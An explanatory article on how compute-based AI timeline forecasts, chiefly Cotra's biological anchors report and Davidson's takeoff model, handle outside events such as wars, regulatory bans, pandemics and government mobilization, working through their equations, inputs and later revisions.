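# How compute-based AI timeline models treat wars, bans, pandemics and mobilization

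## How compute-based timeline models work and where an outside event could enter

A compute-based timeline model forecasts when advanced AI will arrive based on how much computation training it would take. Training is the stage at which an AI system learns from data. Developers measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. Most of these models forecast transformative AI, which would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Some forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do virtually all the cognitive tasks a human can.

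Compute-based forecasts rest on trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms. Wars, legal bans, pandemics and government crash programmes can break these trends in either direction, so the meaning of a forecast date depends partly on how the forecast treats such events.

Compute-based models rest on the premise that the availability of useful computation is the most important factor in AI progress and will probably remain so. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, sets out this premise in its essay *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. Computation is also convenient to use because, as Epoch AI points out in a guide to one of these models, it has a standard unit, while "data" and "algorithms" have none. In support of the premise, the guide notes that researchers had proposed many of the methods behind modern AI decades earlier, but the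 methods became competitive only when more computation was available to run them.

### Requirement, supply and the crossing date

The modeller estimates how much computation it would take to train the AI in question, and how much a developer could obtain in each future year. The forecast date is the first year that supply exceeds the requirement.

Better algorithms complicate the comparison because they do the same work with fewer operations. Modellers therefore use effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. The requirement can then stay fixed at what 2020 algorithms would have needed, while all later algorithmic progress counts as extra supply. Modellers get the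 same date if they instead measure supply in physical FLOP and lower the requirement as algorithms improve.

The supply for the largest training run is a product:

effective compute = dollars spent on computation × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Writing g for a growth rate,

g(effective compute) = g(spending) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(algorithmic efficiency)

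The sum is exact if one measures growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. Losing an order of magnitude from spending reduces the total as much as losing one from algorithms, and faster growth in one term can make up for a setback in another. An outside event that moves the forecast date through supply has to change at least one of the three terms.

Spending rises when developers expect AI to earn more than it costs and when investors or governments will provide the money. It can grow faster than the economy only for a while, so modellers usually cap it, for instance at a share of national or world output.

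*Transformative AI and Compute* describes two ways that computation per dollar rises. Chips can perform more operations for the same price, because of smaller transistors and designs specialised for AI, or they can get cheaper at the same performance. Prices fall once designs settle down, because manufacturers can then spread their research costs over longer production runs. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page put the growth of compute capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. Both spending and cheaper computation contribute to that growth.

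Research increases algorithmic efficiency. The studies that *GATE* (2025) cites found that the computation needed to reach a fixed benchmark accuracy halved roughly every 9 to 16 months.

These inputs are uncertain, so modellers give each a range and run the calculation many times. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* is the simplest version. In each run, transformative AI counts as achievable in a given year if algorithmic progress × investment × FLOP per dollar exceeds the requirement. The probability of arrival by that year is the share of runs that meet this condition. Each run draws its growth rates for spending and algorithms once, at the start, and keeps them until a ceiling starts to limit growth. The spread of dates therefore reflects uncertainty about the trends and the requirement, and no run includes a sudden event such as a factory fire.

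### The four models

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimates the requirement from biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, and projects when a single project could afford it. Davidson (2023), at the same organisation, extended that work into the Full Takeoff Model, a simulation in which partial automation by AI speeds up the research and economic growth that lead to more capable AI. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) takes the direct approach, putting an upper bound on the requirement using neural scaling laws, the measured relationships between an AI model's performance and its size and training data. *GATE*, which Epoch AI released in 2025, models the growth of effective compute as part of the whole economy, where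 an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest in chips, research and everything else.

The models are closely related. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a companion post to Davidson's report, describes the core of Cotra's report as a three-factor model, which the Full Takeoff Model builds on. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which compares the forecasts of a 2022 tournament with Epoch AI's inputs, calls the interactive model similar to Cotra's, except that it estimates the requirement differently and uses more recent data. The Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* differ from the basic design in one respect. They link rising effective compute to a rising share of human tasks that AI can take over, so effective compute crosses many thresholds on the way to full automation.

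### Inside and outside a model

Economists call a change endogenous if the model generates it and exogenous if it comes from outside. Suppose a café owner models the length of the lunchtime queue. A long queue puts some customers off, which shortens the queue, and that effect is endogenous. If a coach breaks down in the street and forty passengers walk in, the surge is exogenous, because nothing in the owner's model could have produced it. If the owner added road traffic and vehicle breakdowns to the model, the same surge would be endogenous.

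AI timeline models differ widely in how much they compute internally. Epoch AI describes its interactive model as extrapolative, meaning that it projects past trends in hardware, software and investment forward. Epoch contrasts it with models such as Davidson's that "endogenize" these trends by representing the economic processes behind them. In a purely extrapolative model, even AI's commercial success is an outside influence on investment, because the spending curve does not respond to it. *GATE* computes investment, hardware progress and software progress internally, but leaves productivity growth from sources other than AI outside the model.

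A government chip programme can therefore be either endogenous or exogenous. In Epoch AI's interactive model it is exogenous whatever prompted it, because spending follows a preset growth rate up to a ceiling. In the Full Takeoff Model, automation raises economic output and output raises spending on training runs, so chip subsidies that a government paid for out of AI-driven growth would be part of the model's feedback. *GATE*'s planner invests in chips whenever they add enough to future consumption. The model therefore already accounts for a government that builds factories because chips have become an excellent investment, but building them out of fear of a rival state would be an exogenous shock, because the model has a single planner with no rivals.

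The criticism that a model "ignores government" may be right about a military crash programme but wrong about subsidies that follow profits, and the only way to tell is to check the model's equations.

### Four forms of shock

A mobilization, meaning a state-led surge of money, people and factories into AI or chips, would raise the growth rate of spending for some years. When the surge ended, growth could return to its old rate from a higher level, so effective compute would stay above its former path and reach the requirement sooner. If the model has a ceiling on spending, however, the surge only brings forward the year in which spending reaches it. A rush to buy also raises prices. In *GATE*, the cost of each unit of computation climbs steeply with the scale of investment because of bottlenecks in the semiconductor supply chain. Slower growth in FLOP per dollar then offsets some of the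 extra growth in spending.

War could destroy chip factories and data centres overnight, while a government that requisitioned private data centres for one national project would suddenly increase that project's computing hardware. To represent such one-off losses or gains directly, a model needs a stock that the event can change. *GATE* tracks a stock of installed computing hardware, which grows with investment and shrinks with depreciation. Epoch AI's interactive model has no such stock and multiplies each year's spending by that year's FLOP per dollar, so a modeller would have to enter bombed factories as a fall in one of those two numbers.

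Losing hardware also need not shrink the largest training run proportionally. In Davidson's model, spending on that run is roughly world spending on computation multiplied by the share used for training. If that share is small, a determined developer can claim more of the surviving hardware. In *GATE*, hardware progress improves only new purchases, so replacement chips would be better than the ones lost. But the same bottlenecks that limit a mobilization would slow the rebuilding.

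A ban could set a lasting legal cap on the computation used in any one training run. *GATE* lets users impose such a cap, or a tax on hardware, and compare the results. If the cap is set in physical FLOP, algorithms can keep improving, so effective compute still rises and may still reach the requirement, though later. To hold effective compute down, regulators would have to tighten the cap as fast as algorithms improved.

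A timeline model can include an outside event as a yearly probability that progress stops. A pandemic bad enough to halt AI development, for example, could strike in any year, and its timing would depend little on anything in a model of computation. Modelers usually represent such an event with a hazard rate, the probability that it happens in a given year if it has not happened already. With a constant hazard rate h, the chance of getting through t years without the event is (1 − h)^t. This lowers the probability that the world stays on the projected path of effective compute but leaves the path itself unchanged. Later dates lose more probability than earlier ones because there are more years in which the event could have struck.

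These pairings of event and form are the most natural ones, but an event can take other forms. A mild pandemic that shut factories for a year would be a temporary change in growth, and a long war could produce all four forms at once. The form affects how a model has to be adjusted. A change in growth, a loss of stock or a ceiling alters a single projected future, so it can be included in one run of the calculation. A hazard rate requires a forecast in probabilities, with some account of what happens in the futures where the event strikes.

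### Explicit, absorbed or left out

A modeller can allow for such events by adding an *explicit term*, a separate variable or probability that a reader can find, change or set to zero. For example, *GATE* has an optional cap on training runs, which is an explicit term when a user switches it on.

An input assumption may also *absorb* an event, meaning that a trend or limit already reflects some of the event's influence even though no variable represents it. Epoch AI's interactive model bases spending growth on data from 2015 to 2022, so the trend includes any effect the Covid-19 pandemic had on AI investment in those years. Limits can absorb events too. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's spending input is a guess at how much large actors, such as governments, would pay to train a transformative AI. Such a limit allows for a state programme without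 assigning a probability to one.

A growth trend can absorb the effects of past disruptions. These effects are easy to overlook and hard to remove, because the growth rate alone doesn't show how much past disruptions affected it. Adding a separate pandemic term to a trend that already reflects a pandemic may count part of the damage twice.

Events that appear in neither way are *left out*. This need not be an error, provided that readers take the result as a conditional forecast: one that holds only if stated assumptions hold, for example that no major disruption occurs. The unconditional probability needs more information. For transformative AI (TAI) by year t,

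P(TAI by t) = P(TAI by t, given no disruption) × P(no disruption) + P(TAI by t, given disruption) × P(disruption)

where "disruption" means one that begins before year t. A model that leaves disruptions out supplies only the probability of TAI given no disruption. If disruptions mostly cause delay, that number is too high as an unconditional forecast; if mobilization is likelier than delay, it may be too low.

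The stated assumptions also differ between forecasts. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) classes the direct approach's output as a forecast of an upper bound on computation, conditional on scaling laws continuing as they have. Davidson simulates takeoff speed, the number of years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. These simulated speeds are conditional on full automation by 2100, which excludes runs where full automation comes later or never but does not concern wars or bans. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gives a separate "unconditional view" of the timeline, which allows for regulation, other delays and the chance that the model is wrong.

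## The biological anchors report: outside events excluded in words

Cotra built her model to help Open Philanthropy judge whether transformative AI could plausibly arrive within 10 to 20 years, which would justify spending more on AI risk and making that work more specific. In an interview published as *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), she defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every 2.5 years instead of every 25.

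The model forecasts only when one project could afford to train a single AI model that would have this effect once copies of it were in use everywhere. Cotra used that date as a proxy for when such AI would arrive.

### Six hypotheses about the requirement

Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation went into producing it. The total includes only a single person's upbringing under one hypothesis, and everything since the first animals with neurons under another.

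Three more hypotheses start from how much computation the brain does per second. Cotra's central estimate was 10^15 FLOP per second, assuming that each synapse fires about once a second and performs one to ten operations each time. She guessed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need ten times as much, partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. She then used measured relationships between a network's size and the data it needs to estimate that training would take roughly 10^30 FLOP multiplied by the "effective horizon length" in seconds. The horizon length is roughly how much experience the AI needs before one can tell whether a change has improved its performance. Predicting the next word in a text gives feedback within about a second, while a research project might take months. Cotra did not know which kind of task training would require,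 so she split the range into short, medium and long horizons.

The sixth hypothesis keeps the brain's speed but assumes that the AI needs only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes.

| Hypothesis | What the estimate counts | Median requirement in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
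| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Training with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Training with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | All six estimates are too low | – | 10% |

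*Grokking bioanchors*, Epoch AI's visual summary of the report, gives the medians but swaps the weights on the short and long horizons. Each hypothesis has a wide range around its median. Cotra told Filan that the combined estimate spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

### What a project could afford

Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. Spending would double every two years, to about $180 billion in 2040, and then grow more slowly until it reached 1% of US GDP. After that it would grow with the economy, at 3% a year. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, summarises this path as a doubling time of 2.5 years.

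The price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. Better algorithms halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the hypothesis, up to a total gain of between one and five orders of magnitude. Multiplying the rates for the years just after 2025 gives growth in effective compute of between 2.3-fold and 2.6-fold a year. Once spending reaches its ceiling, growth falls to between 1.7-fold and 1.9-fold a year.

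For each year, the model then calculates the share of the requirement's distribution that lies below the available supply. That share is 8% in 2030, 47% in 2050 and 78% in 2100, and it passes 50% in 2052. Cotra's overall estimate was a probability of about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. She thought the median could plausibly be as early as 2040 or as late as 2080.

The biological anchors report puts a probability distribution on the computation that training requires, but it uses a single path for supply, with one price of computation and one level of spending for each year. Wars, bans and mobilizations would mainly affect supply, where the model includes no uncertainty. Of the 22% chance that no project can afford the training by 2100, ten percentage points are the weight on "none of these" and the rest comes from hypotheses with very high requirements, so none of it represents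 such events.

### The exclusion and its context

Cotra wrote that she had not tried to model "the possibility of exogenous events halting the normal progress of AI research". Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the direct approach, quoted these words in a comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra's 2022 revision of her forecast.

Cotra gave several reasons why transformative AI might arrive later than the year in which a project could afford it. Developers might lack data or suitable training environments, or struggle to make the AI reliable. Regulation, a global catastrophe or an "AI winter" (a collapse in interest and funding) might also stall research. Her reasons for an earlier arrival were technical. Developers might find a cheaper route, such as a collection of specialised systems. AI that is excellent at some tasks and poor at others might be transformative.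 Progress might also continue past the ceilings she had assumed.

The word "halting" covers a ban or a catastrophe, but not a government crash programme, which would speed research up. Mobilization appears instead in the report's reasoning for its spending ceiling.

Cotra accounted for some of the omitted factors by judgment. According to Epoch AI, she thought the model's near-term probabilities were too high because of unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation, and its long-term probabilities too low because researchers would probably find other paths to transformative AI. She judged that the two errors roughly cancelled around the median, which she rounded from 2052 to 2050.

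That adjustment suits a bottleneck that developers eventually overcome. A constant yearly risk of catastrophe instead takes the most probability from distant dates, where Cotra thought the probabilities were too low. Her correction could still be right overall if new technical paths are likely enough, but it does not replace a hazard rate.

Filan asked her whether the error from things outside the model was larger or smaller than the uncertainty inside it. She thought it was considerable but smaller, given that the uncertainty inside the model spanned 22 orders of magnitude. This is a reasonable answer for errors that can be expressed as more or less computation. A ban is harder to express that way, since it could last 20 years whether the requirement was 10^30 FLOP or 10^36.

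The exclusion matters more because Cotra did not present her dates purely as a conditional forecast. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that the model's results had been roughly close to her "all-things-considered" probabilities at the time. In practice, the same numbers served both as a forecast that left out halts to research and as her overall view, which ought to account for such halts.

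### Looking for a shock among the inputs

An input can still absorb an event that the text excludes, and the model has few enough inputs to check them all.

| Input | Cotra's value | How an outside event could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computation | Halves every 2.5 years, up to a limit | War damage to chip factories, as a slower fall in every year |
| Largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, doubling every 2 years at first | Mobilization, as faster doubling from 2025 onwards |
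| Spending ceiling | 1% of US GDP | Mobilization, as a higher ceiling |
| Growth of US GDP | 3% a year | A depression, as a lower average rate until 2100 |
| Algorithmic progress | Requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a limit | A research ban, as slower progress in every year |
| Weights and requirements of the six hypotheses | As in the table above | No natural way |
| Chance that all six are too low | 10% | A permanent halt, relabelled as a technical obstacle |

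Every input is a starting level, a growth rate, a limit or a weight. None switches anything on or off in a particular year, so a user can enter an event only by spreading its effect over the whole period. For example, a severe depression is hard to represent through GDP growth, because GDP affects only the spending ceiling. Cutting growth from 3% to 2% in every year from 2025 to 2100 would only halve the ceiling in 2100, a loss of 0.3 orders of magnitude.

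The last row comes closest to a shock term. The model accepts one probability for 2025 and another for 2100, so a user could make the figure rise over time, much as the cumulative chance of a catastrophe would. But raising it means claiming that transformative AI needs more computation than all six hypotheses suggest, so a reader who saw only the result would draw the wrong conclusion about the technology.

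**The spending ceiling** does account for an outside event, a government megaproject. From past ones such as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, Cotra estimated that a government might spend about 0.75% of GDP a year for four years. She raised this to 1% for five years, or 5% of one year's GDP in total, because she expected transformative AI to be worth more. If the final training run takes a fifth of the project's cost, the limit on that run is 1% of GDP.

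Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts peak annual spending at 0.4% of GDP for the Manhattan Project and 0.8% for Apollo, so Cotra's ceiling already assumes an effort as large as a national crash programme. But spending in Cotra's model rises smoothly and is still at about half the ceiling in 2040, whereas a state that felt threatened might spend on that scale within a couple of years. Epoch AI estimates that three years of spending at Apollo's peak rate, about $244 billion a year, could produce a training run of 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP about two years ahead of the existing trend, a jump that Cotra's model cannot produce.

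**The slowing trends** are a weaker candidate for an allowance for things going wrong. Cotra expected falling prices and algorithmic gains to level off, but for other reasons. She thought diminishing returns probably explained the slower recent fall in chip prices, and she expected new technologies such as optical computing to help later. For algorithms, she relied mainly on a study of image classifiers from 2012 to 2019, before the Covid-19 pandemic. A modeller who added a shock term to Cotra's projections would therefore double-count very little.

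Other people's projections can reflect the risk of outside events more than Cotra's does. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants included 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. The median superforecaster's answers implied that the price of computation would halve every 4.1 years, compared with every 2.5 years in Cotra's projection. Some participants argued that prices might fall more slowly because of catastrophe or human extinction. Hadshar also found the opposite argument, that Covid had inflated hardware costs and they would come down again. Most of the gap has other causes, including different views on new chip technologies and differences in what the participants were asked. The risk of catastrophe may explain some of it, but nobody can determine how much.

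With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance that the computation for transformative AI is affordable by 2070. When asked directly, the same group gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by that year, defined as economic growth of more than 15% in a single year. The forecasters might have expected wars and bans, which could explain part of the difference. They might also have doubted Cotra's estimate of the computation required, or doubted that any AI would speed up growth that much.

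The conservative and aggressive variants, with medians of 2080 and 2040, describe worlds in which the technology is harder or easier than Cotra's best guess. Progress in the conservative variant is slower from the first year to the last, whereas a war would not affect the trend until it broke out and might be followed by a recovery. The report also gives no probabilities for the variants, so even a reader who took the 2080 median as a picture of a disrupted world would not learn how likely disruption is.

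### Hobbhahn's adjusted weights

An admirer of the report, commenting on Cotra's 2020 announcement post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, urged everyone to start from her framework and adjust up or down for whatever it leaves out. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, did this in 2022 and published two main versions of his own. His "best guess" changed the inputs he thought wrong, chiefly by assuming faster algorithmic progress, and had a median of 2036. His "independent impression" also changed the weights on the six hypotheses to allow for considerations outside the model, including pandemics, wars and disruptions of the global economy, and had a median of 2041.

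| Hypothesis | Cotra | Hobbhahn's best guess | Hobbhahn's independent impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 24% | 30% |
| Genome | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 35% | 31% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 17% | 13% |
| Evolution | 10% | 3% | 5% |

The change in weights cannot explain why the median is five years later. The weight on evolution, which has a high compute requirement, rose from 3% to 5%, as one would expect given Hobbhahn's view that wars and pandemics lengthen timelines. But the short horizon gained six points, while the medium and long horizons lost four each. Averaging Cotra's median requirements (in orders of magnitude) with each set of weights gives a slightly lower figure for the second set. Other inputs also differed between the versions, including a slower fall in chip prices and a larger model.

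Hobbhahn warned readers not to attach much meaning to the exact weights, because it is hard to model something that is not part of the model. Any choice of weights has this problem, since a weight expresses a belief about how much computation a certain kind of AI needs, and a pandemic does not change that amount. Reweighting also moves the forecast for every year, including years before any disruption could have begun. It also mixes two beliefs that should be revised on different evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, judges that AI progress has ruled out the version of the model with a horizon of seconds. A forecaster who accepts this has to redistribute the short-horizon weight, which also changes any allowance for war hidden in the weights, although the evidence had nothing to do with war.

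A separate probability of disruption would avoid these problems, because the forecaster could revise it without changing the estimate of the requirement. In December 2023 Hobbhahn moved his median to 2030 or earlier. Neither set of weights would show how much of his remaining uncertainty he then attributed to outside events.

### Barnett's objection

In his 2022 comment, Barnett asked whether a forecast can reasonably leave out regulation. He wrote that if regulation delayed AI by, say, 20 years, every forecast that assumed no coordinated slowdown would look bad in hindsight because it had omitted one of the most important factors. He accepted that forecasters who state this assumption at the start do not mislead anyone.

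He thought regulation might matter this much because transformative AI would have to take over many management decisions, and he doubted that voters, politicians and officials would let that happen without intervening. The precedents are mixed. Cars, aeroplanes, electricity and computers arrived with relatively few rules, while governments tightly control nuclear power and human cloning.

Barnett then used the model's main premise to argue against the exclusion. If access to large amounts of computation is the key constraint on AI, anyone who controls computation can slow AI down. Chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide, so governments could control them easily. The lockdowns of 2020 had shown how quickly governments act when they see a large enough threat. This is a problem for any compute-based forecast, because the more firmly a forecaster believes that computation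 drives progress, the more effective they should expect a cap on computation to be, and the more it matters if the forecast leaves one out.

Barnett also considered the counterargument that countries racing for a decisive advantage would never agree to slow down. He found it plausible, but noted that people had made similar predictions about nuclear weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had thought only a world government could stop nations from developing and using them, and Barnett did not think events had proved Russell right.

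Another commenter replied that regulation would come too late to matter, because people tend to play down each new AI ability once it exists, so no single event would alarm them in time. The commenter argued that the technologies governments have successfully restrained either caused widespread panic, like nuclear radiation, or were still undeveloped, like human cloning. The commenter also said that governments want powerful AI for themselves, and that the response to Covid-19 faded quickly as it became politicised. Barnett answered that the response had faded in every country except China, regardless of the country's politics, and that restrictions on manufacturing a technology had probably lasted longer in the past. He added that he was predicting attempts at regulation and was pessimistic about heavy-handed rules.

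Much of the disagreement is about when governments would act. Leaving them out of the model does not affect the forecast if they act only after transformative AI exists, but it could matter more than any error in the growth rates if they act while the largest training runs still depend on a few visible factories. Neither side attached a probability to its view, so the exchange supports adding a term for regulation but provides no estimate of its size.

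### A bound on the date

Holden Karnofsky, who co-led Open Philanthropy, defended the report on different grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful. He granted that people who expected AI sooner for unrelated reasons need not change their minds because of the report.

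Epoch AI suggests treating the date when someone can afford to train one enormous model with known methods as a "soft upper bound" on the arrival of transformative AI. This is an expensive, brute-force route, and researchers who find a cheaper one will get there sooner. If the forecast is read as an upper bound, many technical objections don't undermine it, because a better algorithm or design would only make transformative AI arrive earlier.

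Outside events such as a ban, a long war or a collapse of the chip industry, by contrast, would push the true date later, possibly past the bound. The biological comparisons limit the amount of computation required, in wartime as well as in peace. They limit the *date* only on the assumption that supply keeps growing, and excluding outside events protects that assumption. Karnofsky's defence therefore answers objections to the biology better than it answers Barnett's.

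### How the forecast has aged

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040, with a probability of about 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Her revised inputs included how much computation a dollar buys. Hadshar lists three corrections: newer chips were two to three times as powerful as her reference chip, large companies paid one-third to one-half of the rental prices she had used, and developers were using about half of a chip's theoretical capacity instead of a third. Together these raise FLOP per dollar 6- to 13-fold. Cotra also became less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025.

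The largest error was in algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten draws on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared the inputs to Davidson's extension of the model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and the price of computation. But they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while in Epoch's data efficiency tripled each year. Over five years that difference compounds to a factor of about 65. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise finds that the computation needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more.

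Cotra had warned that she had studied algorithmic progress less than any other input. She had assumed slower progress than the image-classifier study found, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to measuring progress on an old, easy task, when algorithms improve much faster on hard problems at the frontier. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030 for AGI.

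The forecast was too late because of one of the model's ordinary inputs, not an outside event. The pandemic that began while Cotra was writing did not stop AI research, and spending stayed near her projection without a wartime mobilization.

Astral Codex Ten treats the absence of disasters as a harmless background assumption, like assuming that no meteor hits the Earth before the necessary computation is available. That is reasonable for meteors, because one large enough to matter is extremely unlikely within a few decades, but Barnett argued that regulation is much more likely. Six years without a halt don't show that the risk is negligible, because even if the chance of a halt were 5% a year, there would be about a 74% chance of going six years without one.

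## The Full Takeoff Model: mobilization absorbed into investment growth

Cotra assumed fixed paths for spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. Davidson replaced those paths with a simulated economy in which AI short of AGI already does paid work, including research on better chips and algorithms. He kept Cotra's distribution for training compute but raised it by one order of magnitude because he expected AGI to be harder to build than transformative AI.

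His main question was how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to full automation. He weighted tasks by what people earned from them in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if the necessary changes would be profitable and an organisation that prioritised them could finish within a year. World output was then roughly $100 trillion a year, and about half of it went to human labour, so AI that could readily automate 20% of tasks could add about $10 trillion a year.

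### The gap and the speed of crossing it

Davidson's best guess was that training AGI would take four orders of magnitude more effective compute than training AI at the 20% mark, or 10^36 FLOP rather than 10^32, both measured with 2020 algorithms. He thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible, because the evidence is indirect. The training run for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was about 300 times as large as its predecessor's, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might close the gap, which suggests five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and ability in humans and other animals suggest about two. The gap would also be narrower if companies found it hard to automate only part of a job, since large-scale automation would then begin only shortly before AI could do everything.

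The length of takeoff equals the gap divided by the growth rate of effective compute. Davidson reaches his estimate in stages in the summary that Open Philanthropy published.

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Human investment alone, by simple arithmetic | 8 years |
| Human investment alone, simulated with more bottlenecks | 12 years |
| The same simulation with automation by AI | 5 years |
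| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 years |

*Monte Carlo analysis*, the results page for those 10,000 simulations, puts the median date of full automation in 2043. In 11% of the simulations, full automation does not happen before 2100. Cotra's model gives 2053 for AGI with the same distribution of requirements.

### Three feedback loops

At each time step, the simulation calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and converts it into the share of tasks AI can do. It then calculates how much software and hardware improve and how much spending grows before the next step.

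For software research, the *Takeoff speeds report*, which is the full text of Davidson's study, starts from a simple equation:

research input = L^(1−f) × C^f

L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has taken over. Research input depends only on L when f is 0 and only on C when f is 1. Better software raises f, because training runs with more effective compute produce more capable AI, and it raises C, because the same chips can run more copies of that AI. Both changes increase research input, which improves software again.

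The hardware loop works the same way, but two things slow it down. Laboratory equipment does a fixed 30% of the work, which AI cannot take over. A better chip design also helps only once factories have made the new chips, whereas a better algorithm can run on every existing chip at once.

The third loop runs through world output:

world output = K^0.5 × L^(0.5(1−f)) × C^(0.5f)

Here K is physical capital, such as machines and buildings, and L and C are the human labour and effective compute that produce goods and services. As AI takes over more tasks, output grows faster and so does spending on computation. If automation raised world output growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest training run would also grow four percentage points faster. The full simulation uses a more complicated equation in which the tasks AI cannot yet do limit how much the other tasks add to output.

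These loops start slowly. If effective compute is growing at 100% a year, AI adds f × 100% to the growth of software research input, which matches the 25% Davidson expected from human investment when f reaches a quarter. AI's contribution to hardware research matches human investment at about the same point. For spending on computation, AI's contribution overtakes human investment only when AI does about 45% of cognitive tasks. Bottlenecks would raise all three thresholds somewhat. Until AI reaches them, the pace depends more on how quickly people invest in AI, a rate Davidson set himself, than on the loops.

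### "Wake up"

Davidson believed that AI short of AGI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output, while investment in AI hardware and software was then in the tens of billions. He used "wake up" for the point at which militaries, powerful governments and the leaders of large technology companies grasp this potential and start to invest accordingly. He thought impressive demonstrations would probably wake them up well before AI was earning such sums.

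In the simulation, wake-up happens when AI can readily automate a set share of tasks. The summary gives this share as 6% in the text and 3% in a footnote. The median date for wake-up is 2036, with a 10% chance of it happening by 2026 and a 10% chance of it happening in 2083 or later.

The growth rates below are instantaneous, meaning that growth compounds continuously. A quantity growing at a rate g is multiplied by e^g over a year, so a rate of 22% means a 25% increase, and a rate of 80% means a 123% increase. Davidson used instantaneous rates because they can be added together.

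| Quantity | Before wake-up | After wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending on hardware research | 4% to 5% | 17% |
| Yearly spending on software research | 20% | 25% |
| FLOP per dollar | About 25% | Rising slowly towards 88% |
| World spending on computation | Chip industry revenue grew at 6% from 2012 to 2020 | 22% |
| Share of the world's computation in the largest training run | Constant from 2030 | About 75%, up to a cap |

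The last two rows add up to 97% growth in spending on the largest training run, or about 2.6-fold a year. Once the share reaches its cap, growth falls to 22%. The 75% is rough, and Davidson guesses 110% elsewhere in the full text.

The model does not derive this surge from investors' decisions. Davidson listed its failure to account for their incentives among the model's limitations and called his assumptions about investment "hacky". When a reader asked about profit incentives, he replied that leaving them out was a significant weakness. He had not modelled firms that choose their investments to maximize future profits, and said that Epoch AI was working on a model that did. He also described how his assumption could fail. AI companies might capture too little of the value they create to pay for training runs costing much more than $5 billion, even after many actors had woken up.

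The timing of wake-up is therefore endogenous, because it depends on AI progress through the loops, but the size of the response is an input. This design suits a state-led surge that follows from AI's usefulness. But if a government began a crash programme because it feared a rival, when AI could automate only 1% of tasks, a user could represent it only by lowering the wake-up threshold or raising the growth rates that apply before it.

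The switch can also only raise investment, because everyone in the model who grasps what AI can do responds by investing more. Governments might respond to the same demonstrations by restricting training, as Barnett expected them to try to do, but the model has no switch for that response.

### How wartime munitions became evidence about chips

Davidson assumed that after wake-up, money would be plentiful and the limit would be how fast the world could make chips. He therefore treated "spending" as roughly a count of chips and ignored the rise in chip prices that a mobilization would normally cause.

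No industry has expanded under quite these conditions, so he looked for partial precedents. Semiconductor industry revenue was the least informative, because ordinary demand had limited it. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms, can grow by taking customers from rivals, so demand constrains it less. Its revenue grew 14% a year from 2011 to 2021 and 29% a year from 2019 to 2021, though its workforce grew only 8% a year.

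Another estimate was based on the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory. If the staff of every existing factory could help set up one more in that time, the number of factories would double every two to five years, or grow by 14% to 35% a year. Davidson considered this estimate optimistic.

His remaining precedent was munitions production in the Second World War, when one industry expanded to meet enormous demand. Output grew between 20% and 45% a year in most of the countries he examined. It grew up to 80% a year in the United States, but from a much lower starting point relative to the size of the economy. He expected chip production to be harder to expand, because its supply chain is far more complicated and because wartime governments had converted existing factories, which would not work for advanced chips.

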